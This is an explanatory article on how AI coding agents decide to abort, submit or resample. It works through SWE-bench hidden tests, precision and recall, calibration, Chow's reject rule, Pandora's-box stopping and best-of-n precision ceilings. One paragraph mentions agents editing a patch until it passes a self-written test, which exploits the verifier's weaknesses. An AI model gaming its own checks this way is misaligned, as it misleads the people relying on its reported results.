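# When an AI agent should stop, submit or sample again: precision, recall and best-of-n selection

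## The choice between stopping, submitting and sampling again

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a command line or a file editor, reads the output and decides what to do next. Eventually it must choose whether to give up, submit what it has or make a new attempt, usually before anyone tells it whether its work is right. How well it chooses depends on how well it can judge its own work. Researchers study this problem mostly in coding agents that fix software bugs, because tests can later show whether a fix was correct.

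### A coding agent and its hidden tests

Django, a Python web framework, used to save uploaded files with access permissions that could differ with file size. Arshinov reported the inconsistency in *Set default FILE_UPLOAD_PERMISSION to 0o644* and asked for a warning in the documentation. The maintainers went further by changing the default setting, and they retitled the report to match. Programmers call a report like this an issue, and fixing one is the standard task for a coding agent.

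The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository, which is the project's whole body of code, as it was before the repair. One complete execution, from first action to end, is called a run or an attempt. According to *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026), the agent usually inspects source files, executes commands and tests, and edits the code until it has a patch, which is a file listing the lines to change. The run ends when the agent submits or reaches a cap on steps or cost, as *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) explains for one small agent program. A finished patch that the agent could submit is called a candidate.

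Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built a benchmark from past repairs of this kind. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. A patch resolves a task if it applies cleanly and all the tests attached to the task then pass.

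OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of those tests. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, and they catch patches that break something else. Both groups are called hidden tests because the benchmark does not show them to the agent. The agent can run self-tests, which are the tests already in the old repository and any that it writes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that passed a check by professional developers. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists later related benchmarks that cover other programming languages or, like SWE-bench Pro, harder and longer tasks.

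Most studies of an agent's judgement count a patch as correct if it passes the hidden tests, which is a usable but rough definition. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 Verified tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. Some tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working repair fails. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, and some of the tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes. A project might also reject a patch that passes. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the automated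 grader and would have rejected many of them. So when a study reports that an agent was sure of a wrong patch, the test is sometimes at fault.

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that the benchmark's official protocol counts a partial repair, a patch that breaks other code and a run without any valid patch equally as failures. A wrong submission therefore scores the same as an abort, so an agent that maximized only its benchmark score would always submit something. Outside the benchmark, a wrong patch wastes a reviewer's time or reaches users, so withholding it has a value that the score doesn't measure.

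### Three actions and no outside check

Aborting ends a run without submitting anything. Submitting ends the work and hands in a candidate as the answer. Resampling spends more compute on another independent attempt at the same task, starting from the untouched repository.

An agent that samples again has several candidates and must submit one. In best-of-n selection, the agent draws n candidates for one task and submits the one that a selector picks. The selector can be a vote among the candidates, a numerical score, a judge model that reads them, or a set of tests. Coverage, which many papers write as pass@n, is the probability that at least one of the n candidates is correct. If every run succeeds independently with probability $p$, coverage is $1-(1-p)^n$. If the agent solves a task one time in ten, ten runs give a coverage of 65%.

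Coverage does not identify which candidate is correct. An agent that picked at random among those ten would submit a correct patch only 10% of the time, the same as if it had stopped after one run. It could reach the full 65% with an external verifier, a check that never errs and whose verdict comes from neither the agent nor its model. Real selectors fall somewhere between these two rates, and one that sometimes accepts wrong candidates has a precision ceiling, a success rate that it cannot exceed however many more candidates the agent samples.

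The hidden tests would serve as an external verifier, but the benchmark runs them only after the agent has submitted. Ordinary software work often has no such test in advance either, because developers write the test for a repair together with the repair. The agent therefore has to assess its own work. It can state its confidence, or someone can estimate that confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. It can also check whether several attempts agree, ask another copy of the model to judge, or run self-tests.

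Self-tests can mislead an agent, even though they look like the best of these because they execute the code and return a definite result. In the Django issue, the old repository contained a test asserting that the default permission was `None`. The merged repair, Django's *Fixed #30004 -- Changed default FILE_UPLOAD_PERMISSION to 0o644*, changed the default in one line of the settings file and rewrote that assertion to expect the new value. An agent that has found the right patch and runs the old test will therefore see it fail, and running the test again cannot show whether the patch is wrong or the test is out of date. Tests the agent writes itself follow its own interpretation, so if it has misread the issue, the patch and the test can agree and both be wrong. Cim and colleagues accordingly treat producing a correct fix and recognising that it is complete as distinct abilities.

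### Precision and recall, counted twice

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on various tasks, each run ends with a patch, and 40 of the patches are correct. The agent scores every patch and submits those above a threshold. The precision of submission is the share of submitted patches that are correct, and recall is the share of the 40 correct patches that the agent submits.

| Rule | Correct patches submitted | Wrong patches submitted | Precision | Recall |
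|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit everything | 40 | 60 | 40% | 100% |
| Low threshold | 36 | 24 | 60% | 90% |
| High threshold | 20 | 5 | 80% | 50% |

Raising the threshold from low to high keeps 19 wrong patches from reaching the user but also discards 16 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong patch does, which the table does not measure.

Precision also depends on the mix of tasks. With the low threshold, the agent submits 90% of its correct patches and 40% of its wrong ones. If those rates stay the same on harder tasks, where only 10 of 100 patches are correct, the agent submits 9 correct patches and 36 wrong ones. Precision drops from 60% to 20%, even though the agent's judgement is no worse. A precision figure from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on another unless the success rates are similar.

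For aborting, the positive class is reversed and becomes a run that will fail. The precision of an abort rule is therefore the share of aborted runs that would have failed anyway, and its recall is the share of failing runs that it aborts. Suppose that the agent aborts 30 of the same 100 runs partway through, and that 26 of those 30 would have failed. Precision is 26 out of 30, or 87%, and recall is 26 out of the 60 failing runs, or 43%. The other 4 aborted runs would have succeeded. They make up 10% of the 40 successes, so the false-abort rate is 10%, and the retained-success recall, which is one minus that rate, is 90%.

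Precision is easy to misread when a paper doesn't name the positive class. The low threshold in the table has a precision of 60% as a rule for submitting. At that threshold the agent also holds back 40 patches, 36 of them wrong, so as a rule for abandoning work it has a precision of 90%. Precision also depends on the base rate, so an abort rule that looks safe on a weak agent can do real damage to a strong one. If 80 of the 100 runs had been headed for success, an abort rule with the same two rates as before (43% of doomed runs caught, 10% of good ones lost) would end about 9 doomed runs and 8 good ones, and its precision would fall to roughly one half.

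Researchers can't measure the false-abort rate on a live system, because they never see how an aborted run would have ended. Instead, they let runs finish, record them, and work out afterwards which ones a given rule would have stopped early.

### Calibration and discrimination

A threshold is applied to a score, which can be good or bad in two largely independent ways. Suppose the agent in the example uses only three levels of confidence. The two thresholds then divide its 100 patches into a top group of 25 (20 correct), a middle group of 35 (16 correct) and a bottom group of 40 (4 correct).

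Calibration is how closely stated probabilities of success match actual success rates. The agent would be well calibrated if it gave the three groups 80%, 46% and 10% chances of success.

Discrimination is the ability to score successes above failures, regardless of the scores' actual values. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, there are 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one correct and one wrong patch. The correct patch scores higher in 1,676 of them, the two tie in 548, and the wrong patch scores higher in 176. The AUROC is therefore (1,676 + 548/2) / 2,400, or 0.81.

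Suppose the agent instead gives the three groups confidence scores of 99%, 95% and 90%. Its average confidence is 94%, but its true success rate is 40%. Experiments have found overconfidence in real agents too. The AUROC stays the same because the groups are still in the same order. A record of past outcomes is enough to correct these scores, for example by replacing 90% with 10%. An agent that gives every patch a score of 40% is perfectly calibrated on these runs, but its AUROC is 0.5, and no adjustment can separate good patches from bad because all the scores are identical.

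To pick the best of several candidates, an agent only needs to rank them. To decide whether the best one is good enough to submit, or whether to run again, it needs a probability that it can weigh against the consequences of a wrong submission or the resources another run would use.

### Knowing the task and knowing the attempt

An AUROC computed over runs of many different tasks can be high because the tasks differ in difficulty, even if the score being tested is no good at judging attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two Django tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which the same agent, using the same model, attempted ten times each. The agent solved the permissions task described above, django-10914, nine times and the other task, django-10973, once. The second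 task goes back to Bowring's *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, which proposed a simpler way to pass a password to a database's client program. The merged fix, Django's *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client*, rewrote the tests along with the code, so the old tests were a poor guide to correctness there too.

Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives each one the failure rate of its task, which is 0.1 for all ten runs of the permissions task and 0.9 for all ten runs of the password task. The score is now a predicted chance of failure, so a pair is in the right order when the failed run has the higher score. The 20 runs contain 10 failures and 10 successes, which makes 100 pairs of a failed run and a successful one. In 81 pairs, the failed run is from the password task and the successful run is from the permissions task, so the order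 is right. In one pair the tasks are reversed and the order is wrong. The other 18 pairs are ties, because both runs are from the same task and have the same score. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50.

The figure of 0.90 is a pooled AUROC, computed over runs from many tasks together. The figure of 0.50 is a within-task AUROC, which compares successful and failed runs of the same task only. To get a single within-task figure for a benchmark, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues average over tasks, weighting each by its number of success–failure pairs; a task that the agent always solves or never solves has no such pairs and drops out. They also hold the model fixed, so that a difference between a strong model and a weak one cannot pass for insight into a run. The two measures are linked by

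$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC over all the other pairs. With two tasks $w$ is 18%. It shrinks quickly as tasks accumulate. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, half of them like the permissions task and half like the password task, only 4,500 of 6.25 million pairs would compare runs of the same task. That is 0.07%. The predictor that ignores the runs would still reach 0.90, and a predictor that really could tell good attempts from bad ones within a task would gain almost nothing in the pooled score from doing so.

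Knowledge of the task is still useful. If the agent aborts every run of the password task and lets every run of the permissions task finish, it ends nine runs that would have failed and one that would have succeeded. Its precision is 90%, its recall is 90% and its false-abort rate is 10%, all at least as good as the abort rule's figures in the 100-run example. Anyone dividing a fixed budget among many tasks can also benefit from using it where success is likely.

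Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues set a stricter condition for stopping. In their view, a task's difficulty can guide how to allocate computation, which model to use and whether to attempt the task at all, but stopping a run already under way requires evidence from that run. They are right that an agent should not start a task it knows to be hopeless. But an agent sometimes discovers the difficulty only after starting, as when a short issue turns out to involve dozens of files. Stopping then makes sense if the money saved goes to a different task. If it goes to a fresh attempt at the same task, the new run faces the same difficulty, so the agent gains only if the abandoned run was worse than a typical attempt.

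Task difficulty cannot help an agent choose among candidates, because they all answer the same task. The predictor with a pooled AUROC of 0.90 gives all ten patches for the password task the same score, so an agent that relies on it has a one in ten chance of submitting the patch that works. A selector that ranked the patches perfectly would choose the working one every time.

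## How costs and error rates set the thresholds

An agent with a finished patch can estimate the probability that the patch is correct, but it also needs a cutoff above which it should submit. That cutoff depends on the value of each outcome. Let a correct submission be worth 1, an abort 0 and a wrong submission $-L$, so that $L = 2$ means a wrong patch does twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

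### The cutoff for submitting

If a patch is correct with probability $q$, submitting it is worth $q - (1-q)L$ on average. This beats the zero from aborting when

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Suppose a correct patch saves a developer two hours and a wrong one wastes half an hour of review. Then $L$, the ratio of the time lost to the time saved, is 0.25, and the agent should submit any patch with more than a 20% chance of being right. If a wrong patch instead passes review and takes 18 hours to trace and undo, $L$ is 9 and the cutoff is 90%.

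Chow studied the same choice in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. The subject was pattern recognition, for example by machines that read printed pages. Such a machine can reject a character it is unsure of and leave it for a second scan or a human inspector. Chow's rule accepts the most probable reading if its probability is at least $1-t$, where

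$$t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}$$

and $W_r$, $W_e$ and $W_c$ are the costs of a rejection, an error and a correct reading. Setting $W_r = 0$, $W_e = L$ and $W_c = -1$ gives $t = 1/(1+L)$, and $1-t$ is then the cutoff above. The formula also covers an abort that isn't free. If giving up costs $K$, perhaps because a user has waited an hour for nothing, the cutoff drops to $(L-K)/(1+L)$.

No other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections, as long as the probabilities are right. But as Chow noted, removing the last errors means rejecting many correct answers. Near a cutoff of 90%, an agent that withholds ten more patches will withhold about nine correct ones and one wrong one.

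Changing $L$ moves an agent along its precision–recall curve, as the 100 patches from the earlier example show. Their success rates were 80%, 46% and 10% in the top, middle and bottom confidence groups.

| Size of $L$ | Patches worth submitting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | All | 40% | 100% |
| 0.11 to 0.84 | Top and middle groups | 60% | 90% |
| 0.84 to 4 | Top group | 80% | 50% |
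| Above 4 | None | – | 0% |

The cutoff applies to each group's own success rate, so overall precision can be above the cutoff even when one group falls below it. At $L = 1$ the cutoff is 50%. The top and middle groups together have a precision of 60%, but the middle group is correct only 46% of the time, so including it lowers the total value from 15 to 12.

A team that can't put a number on $L$ can set a target for the error rate instead. This is the usual approach in selective classification, the machine-learning field that grew out of Chow's work. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces the line from Chow through the learning theory of El-Yaniv and Wiener to later work on deep networks. In that later work, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, pair a classifier with a selection function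 that decides whether to give an answer at all. They fix the highest acceptable error rate among the answers given, which is one minus the precision of submission, and then try to answer as many cases as possible. (They call the share of cases answered "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of best-of-n.)

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes this approach from assigning a cost to rejection and from setting a minimum share of cases to answer. If the probabilities are correct, all three lead to a cutoff on the probability of being right. In the example above, a team that requires 80% precision submits the top group, just as it would if it had set $L$ between 0.84 and 4.

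Most benchmarks set $L$ to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten popular ones and found that nine, including SWE-bench, give no credit for abstaining. The paper proposes telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. This penalty is the cutoff formula solved for $L$, where $t$ here is the cutoff. A cutoff of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives a penalty of 9.

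A model's probabilities can still be wrong when it is given the right cutoff. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such errors can matter on factual questions. The researchers trained a separate selector to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B, a language model, and released an answer only if its estimated probability exceeded a cutoff of 65% or 85%.

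On TriviaQA, the question set that supplied the training data, the selector did better than the model's own calibrated confidence. It answered 30.9% of the questions instead of 20.2%, and the share of wrong answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The researchers then applied it to NQ-Open without recalibrating it. It still beat the model's own confidence, but it scored worse than a system that refused every question. The cutoff formula was unchanged, but the selector's probabilities were no longer accurate on the new questions.

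### The price of another attempt

Resampling adds a third action. Each attempt and its check cost $c$, measured as a fraction of the value of a successful repair. If a repair is worth 20 dollars to the user and an attempt with its check costs 1 dollar, $c$ is 0.05. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar exchange rate between solved tasks and computing costs to study stopping rules on recorded runs.

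The simplest policy is to check each candidate, submit the first one that passes, and draw again after a rejection. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, $s$ the chance that the check accepts a correct candidate and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, derives the value of one more attempt as

$$ps - L(1-p)f - c.$$

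In Emadi's example, the system solves a task 20% of the time, and the check accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones, so 82% of accepted candidates are correct. With $L = 5$ the cutoff is 83%, so each attempt loses 0.02 on average even if computation is free. Allowing more attempts produces more correct submissions but lowers the total value, because the losses from the added wrong submissions exceed the gains from the correct ones.

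If every attempt has the same chance of success and the agent knows that chance, it learns nothing from a failure, and the value of the next attempt stays the same. The agent should then either make no attempts or keep sampling until a candidate passes.

When a candidate gets a graded score, the agent has to decide whether the score is high enough to accept. Economists call this an optimal-stopping problem. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general version in which Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each box holds a reward drawn from a distribution she knows, and she pays a fee to open it. She can stop at any time and keeps only the best reward found so far.

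The solution gives each box a reservation price $z$, at which the fee exactly equals the expected amount by which the box's reward $x$ exceeds $z$. Ignoring delays, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(x - z, 0)] = c.$$

Pandora opens the box with the highest reservation price first, and stops once the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Suppose each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a draw costs 0.02. A new draw beats 0.8 one time in five, by 0.1 on average, so the expected gain is 0.02, the same as the cost of the draw. The reservation price is therefore 0.8, and the agent should draw until it sees a higher score, which takes five draws on average.

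If a box costs $c$ to open and holds a reward $R$ with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing, its reservation price is $R - c/p$. Ranking options by this price can favour one that usually fails. For example, a cheap model might solve a task 20% of the time at a price of 0.02, and a stronger one 50% of the time at 0.10. With $R = 1$ and a perfect check, their reservation prices are 0.90 and 0.80, so the agent should try the cheap model first. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) extends this approach to models whose quality and cost vary with the request and must be learned during use.

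*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies Weitzman's rule to ordinary chat responses. Each response is a box, and its reward comes from a reward model's quality score. The distribution of scores for a new prompt is unknown in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from the responses drawn so far. It sets the reservation price high while the estimate is uncertain, and stops when the best response so far beats that price. Because raw scores are not comparable between prompts, the algorithm first converts each one into an approximate chance that a user would accept the response. In tests on 200 prompts with four models and two reward models, a variant with a fixed quality target matched ordinary best-of-n while drawing 15–35% fewer responses.

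### Where agents depart from Pandora's problem

In the Pandora's box problem, the searcher sees the reward as soon as she opens a box. The algorithm in the experiments by Kalayci and colleagues also sees the reward immediately, because the reward model's score is the measure of success. A coding agent sees only the result of its own check. It can treat the expected payoff given that result as the reward, but only if it knows how often the check is wrong.

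Those error rates can also change during the search. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a verifier reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances when a generator reacts to its verdicts, because the generator can find candidates that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. An agent runs this risk when it keeps editing a patch until the patch passes a test the agent wrote.

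Weitzman's model also assumes that the boxes are independent, so opening one reveals nothing about the others. Attempts at the same task are correlated, because they share its difficulty and often the same misreading of the issue. Weitzman warned that the best strategy could become very complicated if rewards were correlated, because each opened box would also change what the searcher believes about the closed ones. However, *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning rules, although the agent has to recalculate them as evidence comes in.

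The original model leaves out two of the agent's other options, abandoning a run halfway and submitting a patch without checking it. Weitzman lists the first among the model's omissions, describing it as backing out of a research project when its prospects look poor. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, analyses a version in which the searcher may take a box unopened to save the inspection cost, and finds that both the order of search and the stopping rule can change. For a patch with a 70% chance of being correct and $L = 1$, submitting unchecked is worth 0.40. A check that accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones raises the value to 0.57, so it is worth running only if it costs less than 0.17.

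Agents also revise their patches, whereas the reward in a box stays the same. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) models a repair that fixes a wrong candidate with probability $\alpha$ and breaks a correct one with probability $\beta$. If the candidate is currently correct with probability $b$, a repair improves its chances only when

$$b < \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the boundary is 75%. If an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, another round of repair would lower that chance to 78% and add cost.

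### A worked example with three actions

Suppose an agent solves 35% of its attempts, its self-check accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones, and a wrong submission loses as much as a correct one gains ($L = 1$), so the cutoff for submitting is 50%. Out of 1,000 first attempts, 350 produce a correct patch and 650 a wrong one, and the check accepts 315 of the correct patches and 130 of the wrong ones. An accepted patch is therefore correct with probability 315/445, or 0.71, and is worth submitting, while a rejected patch falls below the cutoff, with probability 35/555, or 0.06. Submitting only the accepted patches gains 315 and loses 130, so a fresh attempt is worth 0.185 on average before subtracting the cost of running it.

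Assume first that all tasks are equally hard, with a 35% chance of success on each attempt. After a rejection, the next attempt is still worth 0.185 and costs 0.05, so the agent should keep sampling until the check accepts a patch. The check accepts a patch in 44.5% of attempts, and an accepted patch is worth 0.416. By Weitzman's formula, the value of continuing, called the reservation price, is therefore $0.416 - 0.05/0.445$, or 0.30.

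When the alternative to submitting is worth $V$ instead of 0, the cutoff for submitting rises to $(L+V)/(1+L)$, which is 0.65 here. Submitting a patch with a 0.60 probability of being correct would be better than aborting, but trying again would be better still. An accepted patch has a 0.71 probability of being correct, so the agent should submit it.

Suppose that half the tasks are impossible for this agent and that it solves the other half 70% of the time. The average is still 35%, and every figure for the first attempt stays the same. The check rejects 80% of the patches for impossible tasks but only 31% of those for solvable ones. If the agent attempts 1,000 tasks once each, the 555 rejected patches come from 400 impossible tasks and 155 solvable ones. If it tries those 555 tasks again, the check accepts about 98 correct patches and 89 wrong ones. The value of the next attempt has fallen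 from 0.185 to about 0.015, which is less than almost any realistic price for an attempt.

A rejected candidate is evidence about the task as well as about itself, so it changes how likely later accepted candidates are to be correct. A patch that the check accepts on the first attempt is correct 71% of the time. That falls to 52% after one rejection and to 31% after two, which is below the cutoff for submitting. An agent that ignores earlier rejections will therefore submit patches it should withhold.

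Acceptances are also evidence about the task. After one rejection, the agent could decide to submit only if the check accepts both of the next two candidates. Under this policy, 75% of the patches it submits are correct, and the policy is worth 0.081 before costs. It takes 1.34 further attempts on average, so it is worthwhile if an attempt costs less than about 0.06. This calculation assumes that the check's errors are independent across attempts. If the agent misreads the issue in the same way each time and writes its tests to match, the second acceptance adds little evidence.

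Whether to try again therefore depends on how the solve rate varies across tasks as well as on its average. Researchers can estimate this variation by restarting the same tasks many times.

If the check accepts 60% of wrong patches instead of 20%, it accepts 390 wrong patches along with the 315 correct ones. An accepted patch then has a 45% chance of being correct, which is below the cutoff, so the agent should not submit it. If all tasks are equally hard, that chance is the same however many rejections came before the first acceptance, so waiting for a later acceptance doesn't help and the agent does best not to start. With $L = 0.5$, the cutoff would be 33%, and an attempt with the same check would be worth 0.12.

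The next table gives the value of a single first attempt, before subtracting its price, for four ways of deciding whether to submit. Where the value is negative, the agent should abort instead.

| Submit if | Precision | Recall | $L=0$ | $L=1$ | $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a patch (no check) | 35% | 100% | 0.350 | −0.300 | −1.600 |
| The check accepting 60% of wrong patches passes it | 45% | 90% | 0.315 | −0.075 | −0.855 |
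| The check accepting 20% of wrong patches passes it | 71% | 90% | 0.315 | 0.185 | −0.075 |
| Two independent checks of the 20% kind both pass it | 92% | 81% | 0.284 | 0.258 | 0.206 |

When wrong submissions carry no penalty, as on SWE-bench, checking a single attempt has no benefit and loses some correct patches. At $L = 3$, an agent should submit a patch only if it is at least 75% likely to be correct. Patches that pass one check are correct 71% of the time. Requiring a second independent check raises this precision to 92% but lowers recall from 90% to 81%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses policies of this kind and notes that an agent can stop checking a candidate at the first rejection without changing which candidates it accepts. If all tasks are equally hard, requiring the second check also raises the average number of attempts needed to get an accepted patch from 2.2 to 3.2.

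The 92% figure assumes the two checks err independently. Running the same test twice on the same patch normally gives the same result, so an agent that only repeats its self-test stays at 71%.

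## How errors in self-assessment limit best-of-n selection

An imperfect check limits how much an agent can gain by drawing more candidates. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this limit on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem came with a few tests, and other researchers later added many more. Stroebl and colleagues accepted a program if it passed the original tests, but counted it as correct only if it also passed the added ones. A program that passed the original tests but failed the added ones was a false positive, a wrong candidate that the check accepts. For example, one HumanEval problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, and the original tests missed this error because they contained no decimals.

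Resampling replaces programs that fail the original tests, but on a given problem it does not make a passing program more likely to be correct. Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For many of these models, the error rate was so high that GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, did better with a single unchecked attempt. Such a model cannot match GPT-4o, however many programs it samples.

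People wrote the tests in this study, and Stroebl and colleagues assumed that these tests never reject a correct program. A coding agent usually has to write its own tests, which can accept incorrect programs or reject correct ones.

### The precision ceiling

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for the success rate of an agent that draws $n$ candidates for one task, discards those the check rejects and submits one of the rest at random, or nothing if none remain. The formula uses the same three numbers as Emadi's: the chance $p$ that a candidate is correct, the chance that the check accepts a correct candidate (the true-positive rate, or TPR) and the chance that it accepts a wrong one (the false-positive rate, or FPR).

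A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability $a = \text{TPR} \times p$. The check accepts a candidate of either kind with probability $s = a + \text{FPR} \times (1-p)$. (In Emadi's formula, $s$ stood for the TPR alone.)

The check rejects all $n$ candidates with probability $(1-s)^n$, so the agent has something to submit with probability $1-(1-s)^n$. An accepted candidate is correct with probability $a/s$, and picking one at random does not change that. Multiplying the two gives the success rate:

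$$S = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right).$$

As $n$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and $S$ approaches $a/s$, the precision ceiling. The next table applies this to a task that the agent solves 30% of the time, with a TPR of 0.9 and two values of the FPR. In the remaining cases, the agent submits nothing.

| Candidates | Coverage | Correct (FPR 0.4) | Wrong (FPR 0.4) | Correct (FPR 0.1) | Wrong (FPR 0.1) |
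|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 28% | 27% | 7% |
| 2 | 51% | 39% | 41% | 45% | 12% |
| 5 | 83% | 48% | 50% | 69% | 18% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 49% | 51% | 79% | 21% |

With five candidates, coverage is 83% whichever check the agent uses. The success rate is 48% with the poor check, which has a ceiling of 49%, and 69% with the better one, which has a ceiling of 79%. Going from five candidates to twenty with the poor check would raise the success rate by one percentage point, while switching to the better check and still drawing five candidates would raise it by 21 points.

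Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse an agent that submits the first candidate its check accepts, and relate its success to the difference between the two rates, known as Youden's index. In the notation used here, their result gives the ceiling as

$$\frac{a}{s} = p + \frac{p(1-p)(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})}{s}.$$

If the check accepts wrong candidates as readily as correct ones, the second term is zero and the agent succeeds no more often than it would with a single unchecked attempt.

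*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested how selection worsens when a known share of a perfect check's verdicts is reversed. A small language model answered school mathematics questions from GSM8K, and a single answer was correct 20.9% of the time. With 32 answers per question and a perfect check, the success rate was 77.2%, equal to coverage. It fell to 53.1% with 10% of the verdicts reversed, 28.7% with 30% reversed, and 21.1% with 50% reversed. A check that looked only at the answer's format gave about the same success rate as the 50% case, at 21.3%.

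Reversing 10% of verdicts gives a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. If the model had a 20.9% chance of answering each question correctly, the ceiling would be 70%, well above the measured 53.1%. But coverage would then have been 99.9%, higher than measured, so the questions must have differed in difficulty. On a question the model almost never gets right, nearly every answer the check accepts is wrong, which probably explains most of the shortfall.

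The FPR also depends on which model writes the candidates. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. An FPR measured with an old model may therefore be far too low for its replacement. This is consistent with the earlier finding that weaker models produce more false positives, because that finding concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar's figure is the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose that the weak model is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, and that the tests accept every correct program. The ceilings would then be 88% for the weak model and 95% for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them.

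Iyengar's formula assumes that candidates for the same task are independent. This assumption fails when an agent repeatedly misreads the issue in the same way. The check can then accept almost every wrong patch on some tasks, even though its average false positive rate (FPR) looks modest. Letting the FPR vary by task captures part of this effect, but Iyengar notes that the formula does not model near-duplicate candidates.

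### When more candidates do harm

In every row of the table above, correct and wrong submissions stand in the same proportion, 27 to 28 with the poor check and 27 to 7 with the better one. More candidates only make it less likely that the agent submits nothing. If a wrong submission costs $L$ times what a correct one gains, best-of-n is worth

$$\frac{a - L \times \text{FPR} \times (1-p)}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)$$

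on average. The fraction does not depend on $n$, and the bracket always grows with it. If the fraction is positive, the agent should draw as many candidates as it can, and if it is negative, it should draw none. A finite best number above zero requires something else, either a price per candidate or uncertainty about how hard the task is.

If the agent has to order all its candidates in advance, a deduction for each one is enough to limit how many it should order. Each candidate matters only if the check rejects all the earlier ones, so each adds less value than the one before. Suppose each candidate deducts 0.05 from the agent's payoff and wrong submissions carry no penalty. The best number is then five with the better check and three with the poor one. If a wrong submission carries a penalty of $L = 1$, the best number is four with the better check, and the agent shouldn't order any with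 the poor one.

An agent that draws candidates one at a time can instead submit the first one the check accepts. Its success rate is the same, because the first accepted candidate is as likely to be correct as any other accepted candidate. With the better check and a limit of five, it draws only 2.6 candidates on average. If the agent knows how difficult the task is, the price of drawing candidates does not by itself give it a reason to stop at any particular number.

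Uncertainty about a task's difficulty gives an agent a reason to stop sampling. Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect by giving each correct program a reward of 1 and subtracting 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each false positive. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though sampling was free. With a penalty of 4, it was at most five for all four models in their main comparison, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

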